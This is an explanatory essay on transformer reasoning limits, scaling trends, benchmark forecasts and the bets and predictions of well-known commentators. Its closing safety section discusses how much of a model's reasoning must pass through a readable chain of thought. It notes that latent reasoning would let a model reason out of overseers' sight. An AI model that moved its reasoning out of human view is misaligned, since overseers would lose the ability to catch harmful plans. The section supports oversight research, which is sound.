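
*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) proposes that fine-tuning may only need to find a vector that pushes the model's internal state towards the right concept. The original model already represents concepts such as Paris and uses them to answer many kinds of question. A vector for Paris would therefore reduce the error on every distance at once, and would also allow the model to answer questions about food. In experiments on the city and function tasks, the researchers trained such a vector directly and added it only at the tokens of the code name.

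On this account, training searches among concepts that the model already has, which resembles choosing the best hypothesis from a list. The true explanation might then be missing from the list, a weakness that van Fraassen pointed out. The experiment doesn't test this, because all five hidden places were well-known cities. The function task provides some evidence of greater flexibility, since models learned functions with large constants, such as x + 883. That function is unlikely to have been common in the original training data, though addition and 883 are both familiar.

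In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) put the possible explanations in the training data and the observations in the prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, without examples of their replies. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross replies only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then gave the model sample replies, presented as its own, and asked about its name and behaviour.

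A result counted as abduction only if the samples made the right name more likely than it was without them, and more likely than the other names. GPT-4o met both conditions for Pangolin but mostly failed on the other two chatbots. Seeing replies full of words that began with vowels even made it less likely to name Axolotl. It was better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot, which suggests that part of the difficulty was getting from the behaviour back to the name.

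Pangolin, the successful case, needed the least inference, and may have been easiest because German text is so closely associated with the word "German" in its description. Recognising Albatross requires checking that its answers are false, and recognising Axolotl requires noticing the first letters of words, which a model that reads whole tokens doesn't see directly. In a second experiment, GPT-4o learned to write like Axolotl more fully if it had first trained on the description, so the stored facts affected its later learning even though it rarely gave the right name from samples.

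These experiments make it plausible that models form some of their picture of the world by abduction, because training can favour a hidden fact that explains many separate observations. They are weaker evidence that this happens on a large scale in ordinary training. Treutlein and colleagues built datasets around a few hidden facts, most of which had a code name that the model could link to what it learned. Ordinary training text is more varied and contains many irrelevant documents, which could make hidden facts harder to find, although the researchers suggest the variety might also help. They thought the models of 2024 were too unreliable to piece together complex dangerous knowledge that developers had removed from the training data.

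## How reasoning improves with scale

Many of the weaknesses that researchers measured in 2024 and 2025 shrank or disappeared in later models. Besides making models larger and training them on more data, developers have greatly increased the amount of reinforcement learning and the number of tokens a model writes per question. These changes affect serial computation in different ways.

### What developers increase

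| What increases | Serial steps in one pass | Serial steps before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | No change | No change |
| Parameters, through longer vectors | Slightly more | Slightly more |
| Parameters, through more layers | More, in proportion | More, in proportion |
| Reinforcement learning | No change | More, if the model learns to write more |
| Tokens written per question | Almost no change | More, in proportion |

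Two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in serial depth. Sheffield and colleagues' formula gives an 80-layer model with vectors of length 8,192 a serial depth of 6,880 operations. Doubling the length of the vectors roughly quadruples the parameters in each layer, because the weight matrices grow in both directions, but raises the depth only to 7,200. Using 320 layers instead adds about as many parameters and raises the depth to 27,520.

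Training on more data doesn't give a transformer more serial steps, but it can help training find weights that use the steps the model already has, as it did for Yao and colleagues' four-hop questions. So when a larger model trained on more data reasons better, we can't tell from the improvement alone whether the model needed more layers.

### Sudden gains and harsh scoring

Wei and colleagues reported in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some abilities, including multi-step reasoning, seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. On a typical graph, accuracy stays near random guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then rises steeply.

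The way researchers score a task can make improvement look abrupt. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the team behind BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests from 2022, had already noticed that abrupt jumps disappeared when they gave partial credit. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued more generally, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that the jumps come from all-or-nothing measures such as exact match, while the probability a model gives to the right tokens improves smoothly.

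Suppose a task needs ten skills and a model applies each one correctly with the same probability, independently of the others. It completes the task only if it gets all ten right, so we raise the accuracy per skill to the tenth power, just as for a chain of ten steps:

| Accuracy per skill | Skills right, on average | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
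| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

When a model's accuracy on each skill rises from 50% to 70%, it still almost never completes the task, but when that accuracy rises from 80% to 99%, its success rate on the task goes from 11% to 90%. A short test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model with 60% accuracy per skill has about a 55% chance of getting all of 100 questions wrong.

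Real skills aren't independent or equally strong. If they tend to fail together, the model succeeds more often than the table suggests. If nine skills each succeed 99% of the time and the tenth succeeds 20% of the time, the overall success rate is 18%, and almost all further progress depends on the weak skill. That skill might appear abruptly, as induction heads do during training. The arithmetic therefore shows how smooth gains can look sudden, but it doesn't rule out gains that really are sudden.

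A forecaster might also reply that a smooth measure is little help if researchers find it only after the jump. Even if they find it beforehand, they still have to convert accuracy per skill into success on whole tasks to predict when a model will complete them. If the forecast is 95% accuracy per skill and the true figure is between 93% and 97%, success on a ten-skill task could be anywhere from 48% to 74%. The number of skills is usually unknown too. At 90% accuracy per skill, a model completes a ten-skill task 35% of the time but a twenty-skill task only 12% of the time. And for many purposes whole-task success is the relevant measure, since a single false step makes a proof invalid.

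Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Its example is adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step. This jump came from a change in how people used the models, so extrapolating from model size would not have predicted it, even with a perfectly smooth measure of performance.

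### Forecasting a jump

One approach predicts a model's abilities from its pretraining loss, its average error in predicting the next token of ordinary text, instead of its size. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a 2024 argument by Du and colleagues that abilities follow this loss more closely than the number of parameters, and that an ability often appears when the loss falls below a threshold. A small model trained on a lot of data and a larger one trained on less would then gain the ability at about the same loss. If this holds for a given task, extra layers matter mainly because they help lower the loss.

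The same paper cites a correlation of about −0.95 between 31 language models' scores on twelve benchmarks and the number of bits they needed to encode each character of text, where fewer bits mean better prediction. This is strong evidence that better predictors of text generally do better on the benchmarks, but it is less useful for predicting when a particular ability will appear.

Researchers can forecast a model's score on a task by predicting its loss from the amount of computation, then its score from the loss. The second step is difficult if every existing model is still on the flat part of the curve, where a lower loss barely changes the score. A method from 2024 addresses this by fine-tuning small models on the task, which makes the ability appear at a smaller scale. Researchers can measure how far fine-tuning moves this threshold and estimate where it would lie without fine-tuning.

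*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that predictions of task scores remain much noisier than predictions of loss. One reason is that training after pretraining can change a model's scores considerably without changing the amount of computation used for pretraining.

A flat average can also conceal movement that a forecaster could use. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by difficulty and found that easy and hard ones followed different curves. With made-up scores for four model sizes, the pattern looks like this:

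| Questions | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 50% | 45% | 60% |
| Hard | 30% | 20% | 25% | 35% |
| Average | 35% | 35% | 35% | 47.5% |

The first three averages are identical because the two groups' scores move in opposite directions. The overall score starts rising sharply when scores on the easy questions begin to improve again. Wu and Lo use the separate curves to predict where this happens and how well larger models will do.

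Abilities can also appear suddenly within a single training run, and runs that differ only in their random starting point may gain the same ability at different times. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) claims to predict the time for each run. Its main contribution is a stricter test of such predictions, in which a forecaster must state a time in advance, with a margin of error. The test also includes runs in which the ability never appears, because the researchers removed the necessary data or chose an architecture that prevents it. Without these runs, a method that always predicted a jump would look better than it is. Such forecasts could help a developer monitor a run, but a developer deciding whether to pay for a much larger model needs a forecast before the run begins.

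### A scaling law for inferring missing facts

Most scaling laws predict loss on ordinary text, where reasoning is mixed with vocabulary, grammar and memorised facts. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025) instead trained models from scratch on knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts such as "Ann is Beth's mother" and "Beth is Carl's mother". It then tested whether the models could complete facts missing from the training data, such as "Ann is Carl's grandmother", without writing any intermediate steps.

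Larger models didn't always do better. With enough training, smaller models reached the same lowest loss on a given graph as larger ones, so each graph had a smallest sufficient size. This size grew roughly in proportion to the graph's search entropy, a measure in bits of how complex the graph is to search. The models could handle at most about 0.008 bits per parameter, or one bit for every 125 parameters:

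parameters needed ≥ search entropy / 0.008

A model would therefore need at least 125 million parameters to reason over a graph with a search entropy of one million bits. That minimum would double if the graph's search entropy doubled, but using 250 million parameters for the original graph would bring no lasting benefit.

This law concerns how much a model must store and search, not how many facts it must combine in sequence. Yao and colleagues found that the number of layers had to grow with the number of hops. The two results are compatible, since a graph could contain millions of facts that are only two hops apart, or a few hundred that form long chains. Both results come from small models trained on artificial facts, so the figure of 125 parameters per bit probably doesn't apply to a language model trained on ordinary text.

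### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually relies on answers that a program can check. In a common method, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training raises the probability of the attempts that scored above the group's average. This can change which computations the model performs and what it writes, but not what the architecture can express in one pass, because the model keeps the same layers.

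Researchers disagree about whether this training creates abilities or only brings out those of the base model, the model as it was before reinforcement learning. They often compare the two models using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256). Suppose it has this success rate on two problems, and reinforcement learning raises one rate to 100% and lowers the other to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 1% to 50%, but the average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%. The trained model is far more reliable on a single attempt but solves a narrower range of problems.

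*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes two views of reinforcement learning. One is that it only brings out existing abilities, and supporters point out that a model gets no reward for a solution it never produces. The other is that it adds abilities, and supporters cite experiments on artificial tasks, such as combining given numbers to reach a target, where pass@k rose substantially after training.

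The paper takes the second view, and explains that training might get past the missing reward if the model practises on simpler problems that need only some of the steps. Suppose a hard problem needs twenty steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It then solves the problem about once in a million attempts, and has only a 0.02% chance of solving it in 256. If practice on simpler problems raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model solves the hard problem 36% of the time in one attempt and almost certainly in 256. The pass@k measure counts this as a new ability, although the base model could already do each step half the time. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether a reliable combination of old skills counts as a new skill.

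There is also evidence that base models already have many of the abilities that reasoning models use. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites work from 2025 that found backtracking and checking in base models, and a study by Venhoff and colleagues suggesting that reasoning models mainly learn when to use such methods. In 2026, Wang and colleagues found that starting the response with a short cue, such as "Alright" for the Qwen3 model, recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning. Since a single word can hardly teach mathematics, the model in that case must already have had most of the ability.

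*What RL Brings to Reasoning* compares several of these explanations for one pair of models on hard competition problems. Its subtitle describes the gain as "a few decisions the base model would not make". A few decisions can matter a lot in a long chain of reasoning, because later steps build on them. Reinforcement learning can also change a model's method, as it did for Mirtaheri and colleagues' route-finding models. Those models already found some routes before this training.

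### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of recent progress comes from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR has models attempt more than a hundred software tasks, about eight times each, and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

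chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon.

These are METR's estimates for a series of leading models. Most appear in Timothy B. Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026):

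| Model | Release or test | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The last two figures are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and failed too few to show the limit of its ability. METR gave only a lower bound for Mythos Preview, and considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. Most of the human times for long tasks are also estimates. When METR (2026) expanded the set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks.

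Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the rise in time horizon from GPT-4 to o1 falls within this range, so it may exaggerate how much the models improved.

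The growth rate seems more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for attempts in which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An untested bias could change the doubling time too. If METR recruited stronger experts for harder tasks, those tasks would seem shorter than they should.

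*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) presents new results that include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

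The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account of two such tasks. Models designed new evaluations for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning may partly explain why the models did worse on tasks like these, because it is easier to apply where a program can check the answer.

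### Real work and FrontierMath

Ordinary work gives lower figures than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task on their own, complete the company's research tasks:

| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

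By this measure, agents succeed about half the time on tasks that take a few hours. Success also depends on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run trained models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these data and similar figures from Google to argue that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while the benchmark trend implies tasks 33 and 41 times longer. Some gap is unsurprising because METR's human times come from generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster. Naam's figure for OpenAI also includes his own correction for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Still,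 a tenfold difference in speed wouldn't account for the whole gap.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, also tried recent models on its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its general index of AI capabilities.

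Progress has been fastest in mathematics. FrontierMath is Epoch's set of original problems with answers that a program can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish the best models. The first score is from the original 50 problems, and the second is from a corrected set of 43 that Epoch released in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Wrong answers in the original set could have lowered early scores, but they can't account for most of the rise.

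### Why these scores don't isolate the architecture

A time horizon or a FrontierMath score measures a whole system rather than the model alone. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran most models inside an agent scaffold (software that connects a model to its tools) and altered it slightly for o1. Between GPT-4 and Astra, developers changed the training data, added reinforcement learning, let models write far more and gave them better tools, so the rise in scores reflects all of these changes together.

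Depth probably contributed little directly. If Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, it is about 600 times as long as GPT-4's, yet OpenAI's chief scientist says the two models' depths are within a factor of two of each other. If he is right, most of the additional serial computation must come from the text the model writes and the programs it runs. Astra can also do much more without written steps than earlier models could. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates its horizon without them at roughly 30 minutes, although it uses different tasks from METR's.

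The time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how many serial steps it requires. A person might spend a day checking 500 independent files, which a computer could do in parallel, or a few minutes following a long series of cup swaps, where each step depends on the last. A model could therefore reach a much longer time horizon by learning more facts and making fewer careless errors, without combining more steps in sequence.

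Differences in a model's performance between subjects also suggest that training affects reasoning. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores a record 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics, but 164 on its index for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Astra has the same number of layers for both subjects, so depth alone can't explain why it leads only in mathematics.

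## What the limits predict about future models

Benchmark scores reflect many changes at once, so their trends can't tell us which future failures would come from limited depth. A proved limit can support such a forecast, but only under these conditions:

- The number of serial steps that the task needs grows with its size.
- The answer has to be exact.
- The system has no written steps, loops or tools that could supply the missing steps.

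### When the conditions hold

It is often hard to tell whether a task's serial length has to grow. A circuit of fixed depth can add long numbers, for example, even though addition looks serial. Predicting a system called Rule 110 probably has no such shortcut. The system is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and in every round each cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Predicting one cell after n rounds from an arbitrary starting row is P-complete, so it is as hard to speed up with parallel computation as any problem in P. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* calls a problem inherently serial if no polynomial-size circuit can solve it with a depth that is a fixed power of log n. Predicting Rule 110 is inherently serial in this sense if, as most theorists believe, some problem in P is.

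Tracking five cups isn't inherently serial by this definition. If the usual conjecture holds, no fixed number of layers can track them through lists of every length, but the number of layers only has to grow slowly. Merrill and Sabharwal's formula gives 4 × 20 + 5 = 85 layers as enough, in principle, to track about a million updates in one pass, and Mistral-Large already has 88. So the limit implies that any given model must fail at some length, but that length could be greater than any prompt people use. If an 88-layer model loses track after 50 updates, it more likely hasn't learned the method than has too few layers.

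The proofs concern exact answers in the hardest cases. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* accepts that a parallel method may handle most cases in practice, or give a good enough approximation. For example, predicting where every molecule of a gas will be in one second may require simulating each collision in order, but a short formula gives the pressure.

The last condition depends on how people run the model. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* distinguishes an architecture from a model, which is an architecture plus a way of running it. A long chain of thought lifts the TC0 limit, but running a network repeatedly doesn't always add serial steps. Diffusion models refine a noisy draft over many rounds. The paper proves that if one round is in TC0 and the answer has a fixed size, the whole process stays in TC0 however many rounds it takes. The theorem assumes that training for the usual objective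 has gone well, so it may not cover designs that use the rounds differently.

### Four tasks

Of the tasks below, only tracking updates clearly meets the conditions, and only if the system has to answer in one pass.

| Task | More layers | More written tokens | Tools | What no theorem settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking a long list of updates | About four extra layers are enough for twice as many updates | About one token per update is enough at any length | A short program gives the exact result | Whether training finds the method, and how often the model slips |
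| Answering a two-hop question at once | May help if the model stores the two facts in the wrong order | Writing down the bridge entity leaves two easy questions | A search can supply a missing fact | Whether the model can combine facts it learned separately |
| Proving a theorem | Each pass can look further ahead | There is room for a long proof and for failed attempts | A proof checker catches false steps | How well training guides the search |
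| Explaining an anomaly | One pass can test more complicated hypotheses | There is room to work out what each hypothesis predicts | Measurements supply new evidence | Whether the model thinks of the true explanation |

A two-hop question needs two lookups in sequence, no matter how many facts the model knows, and a model with dozens of layers has room for both. Adding layers alone might not help, since Balesni and colleagues' models still failed when the facts were stored in the right order.

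Checking a written proof takes time polynomial in its length, but finding one may take exponentially many attempts. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* notes that for problems harder than P, the main obstacle is the total amount of computation, not the order in which it happens. Every other program faces the same obstacle, so it doesn't tell us where transformers in particular will stop. The size of the search depends heavily on how well the model guesses the next step. If a proof has 20 steps and each offers ten plausible moves, a blind search faces 10^20 sequences. A model that can narrow each choice to two moves faces about a million.

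Explaining an anomaly can fail even with unlimited computation. Suppose a warehouse freezer warms up every Friday night. With more layers or tokens, a model could more carefully compare possible causes, such as a worn door seal, a drop in voltage and a weekly defrosting cycle. But if a cleaner props the door open on Fridays and the model doesn't generate that hypothesis, comparing the others more carefully won't find the cause. Camera footage might reveal it, because it would add information that wasn't in the prompt.

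### What each side expects, and what would refute it

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has argued for decades that neural networks aren't enough on their own. He favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines them with explicit rules and programs. In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed* (February 2026), he cited Song, Han and Goodman's survey as evidence that the newest systems still had major problems with reasoning. (He disclosed that Goodman had worked at his first startup.) In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (April 2026), he claimed vindication for Apple's study of the Tower of Hanoi. He doesn't dismiss every success, though. Reasoning models have reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) quotes him and the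 computer scientist Ernest Davis on how difficult that contest is.

In November 2026 Marcus accused AI companies of hiding how far they had already moved toward his position. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports his claim that since late 2023 they have surrounded their models with conventional programs while telling the public that they only make the models bigger. The article's main example is Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, whose source code of more than 500,000 lines became public by mistake in March. Researchers at two universities estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out.

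The number of lines doesn't show which part does the reasoning. In the expert systems of the 1980s, the rules contained a specialist's knowledge. In today's systems, according to Infobae, the knowledge comes from the model, while the harness manages permissions, tools and memory. A harness can still matter a great deal, but if every model with a harness counts as neurosymbolic, only a model that did equally well without one would be evidence against Marcus.

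A bet made in December 2024 provides a clearer test. Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and translating proofs from ordinary mathematical language into a form that a computer can check. Others are much harder, such as making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize with little or no human help. If AI systems can do at least eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. The terms allow some tailoring to each task and don't exclude harnesses, so Marcus could lose the bet and still hold his view of neural networks on their own.

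Yann LeCun objects to what language models learn from. In a podcast interview in May 2025, he said that making these models larger would not by itself lead to human-level AI. According to Fortune (2025), his reason is that they predict text instead of truly understanding the world. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reports that he was also advising researchers not to work on language models. His new company, AMI Labs, is trying to build systems that learn from the physical world. At Brown University (2026), he described these as world models, which would learn from video, sound and other data to predict what happens after an action, and could use those predictions to plan.

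This argument is separate from the depth limits and from LeCun's older argument about compounding errors. A transformer trained on video would have the same limit on a single pass as one trained on text. Planning with a world model could add serial steps, because each prediction starts from the previously predicted state, but a language model can also add serial steps by writing intermediate text.

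LeCun's most testable claim, as Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* summarises it, is that a language model has an enormous memory but does not invent new solutions. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture, which is evidence against this claim. LeCun could reply that the model recombined known methods, or that a reasoning model is more than a scaled-up language model. His broader claim comes with no deadline or specific task. If a system trained mainly on text planned reliably in unfamiliar physical settings, that would refute at least his argument for world models.

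*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* treats the limits as real but removable. It predicts that progress on many important problems will require more serial computation, from written steps or looping designs, and that adding parallel computation won't be enough. It cites an experiment in which one longer chain of reasoning did better on four mathematics benchmarks than a vote among shorter chains with the same total number of tokens. In another result it cites, an eight-layer network controlled a simulated humanoid body better than a four-layer network 16 times as wide. These results fit the hypothesis, but voting is only one way to use parallel computation, and deeper networks can do better for reasons other than serial steps.

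Two kinds of result would count against this position. If a fixed-depth model kept solving a supposedly serial task exactly, in one pass, at lengths far beyond what any known construction allows, the task might have a shortcut. And if successive generations of models had all the written steps and tools they needed but still failed at about the same length, a lack of steps wouldn't have been the main problem.

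Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, emphasizes scale and training. According to Infobae, in a February 2026 podcast he revisited his 2017 hypothesis that clever new methods matter less than computing power, data and the amount of training. The hypothesis doesn't contradict the theorems, because it doesn't require the model to answer in one pass, and training can teach the model to write longer chains of reasoning. It would count against the hypothesis if models stopped improving despite much more computation and data, and then improved again only because of a new design.

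Anthropic has also predicted that "powerful AI" will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* discusses this forecast, which describes a system that would be more skilled than the most capable people and could work on its own for days or weeks. If no such system exists by the end of 2027, the timing will have been wrong, though Amodei could still be right about what drives progress.

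Much of this dispute is about how models handle messy real-world tasks, rather than about serial steps. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, one of the biggest open questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI) is why models struggle with these tasks but do well on well-defined ones. Researchers have tried to measure this gap by having models run simulated vending machines, organise live events and manage a real café. Circuit theorems don't predict how well a model will deal with staff or suppliers.

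### Predictions that named a task

A forecast is easier to score if it names a task and a date. Elon Musk predicted that in 2025 AI would probably be smarter than any single human. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of such forecasts, rates this "mostly false" but adds that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. The forecasts in the table below are more specific. They come from that review, from Marcus, in *Review of past predictions*, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and from Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), whose author works at METR.

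| Forecaster | Prediction | For | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus | No single system will do more than four of the ten tasks in his bet | End of 2025 | Right, by his own count |
| Aidan McLau | An OpenAI o-series model will probably (60%) solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics | 2025 | Wrong |
| Victor Taelin | The company HOC will have a program that proves theorems in a proof assistant as well as he can | End of 2025 | Wrong |
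| Median expert in the institute's survey | The best score on a set of hard programming problems will be 14% | 2026 | Too low, since the best score is at least 33% |
| Planned Obsolescence | How capable models will be at software engineering | 2026 | "Much too conservative", the author wrote a month later |

The optimists in this small sample expected too much of 2025, while the two forecasts for 2026 were too cautious. A 60% forecast that fails isn't a serious mistake by itself, and reviews tend to pick out memorable claims, so we can't conclude much from the totals. None of these predictions came from a theorem about depth, so their success or failure doesn't test the theorems.

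Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. Several were easy to satisfy. For example, his prediction that reasoning mistakes would "continue to haunt generative AI" would be true even if the mistakes became much rarer. Others were about regulation, copyright lawsuits and electricity. A more informative prediction, which he made with low confidence, was that models like o1 might become very good at tasks for which developers can create good artificial training data, but only slightly better than GPT-4 at other tasks. The first half fits the later progress in mathematics and programming. The second half was too pessimistic about the models of 2026, although they are still weaker on tasks that require judgement.

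In an earlier claim with no deadline, Marcus (2023) wrote in *Math is hard* that language models "still don’t truly understand multiplication", however much data they train on. He was responding to a 2-billion-parameter model that still made many mistakes after training on 50 million arithmetic records, and he gave no credit for coming close. By 2026 Qwen3.5-397B could do about nine in ten four-digit multiplications correctly without writing out steps. That is better than a sceptic might have expected, but still much less reliable than a calculator. Multiplication is in TC0, so the depth limits gave no reason to expect permanent failure.

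The expert forecast in the table is from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In September 2025, it had also found that both experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts) had underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks.

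GPT-5.2's jump on LiveCodeBench Pro was a large improvement for a single model, but it added only two problems to those that AI could already solve. A reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had solved one each and three between them, while GPT-5.2 solved five.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, may contain another forecast that is too cautious. The median expert gives a 50% chance that by 2030 a model will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon is about 40 hours and its 80% horizon is a quarter of that, or about 10 hours, the model has already passed this mark. Both the 40-hour figure and the ratio are uncertain.

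The same survey puts the median date for AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Fast progress on benchmarks is some reason to expect an earlier date, but we can't infer from it how much earlier, because the definition of AGI covers far more than programming problems.

### Why this matters for safety

An AI system that reasons badly in an unfamiliar situation can cause an accident. For example, an agent that makes hundreds of changes to a hospital's servers might lose track of which backup is current and delete the wrong one. Better reasoning would prevent this mistake, but it would also make a system with a badly chosen goal more capable of harm, because the system could complete a long plan.

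A limit on what a transformer can do in one pass offers little protection against either danger. An agent can normally write out intermediate steps and use tools, so developers need to test the whole system as people will use it. High scores in mathematics don't show that the system is safe, because an accident may happen when the model overlooks an explanation.

Limits on serial computation are useful for overseeing future models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that in a standard transformer, long enough serial reasoning has to pass through the chain of thought. Their example is planning a series of actions with uncertain outcomes. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with input size can't solve this problem in general, so a model would struggle to do much planning in a single pass. If hard serial tasks require written steps, people can read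 part of the reasoning and may notice a mistake or a harmful plan before the system acts. As with other forecasts based on these limits, no theorem establishes how hard a task must be before a particular model has to write out its steps.

Latent reasoning would let a model do long serial computations without writing them out, and stronger reasoning within one forward pass would let it do harder tasks before it had to write anything. Either change would leave less of the reasoning for people to read.

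Sheffield and colleagues expect the amount of serial computation between readable steps to grow slowly if developers keep scaling standard transformers, but it could grow a lot if developers adopt latent reasoning. They want developers to track and report this amount alongside direct tests of how much people can learn from a model's written reasoning.
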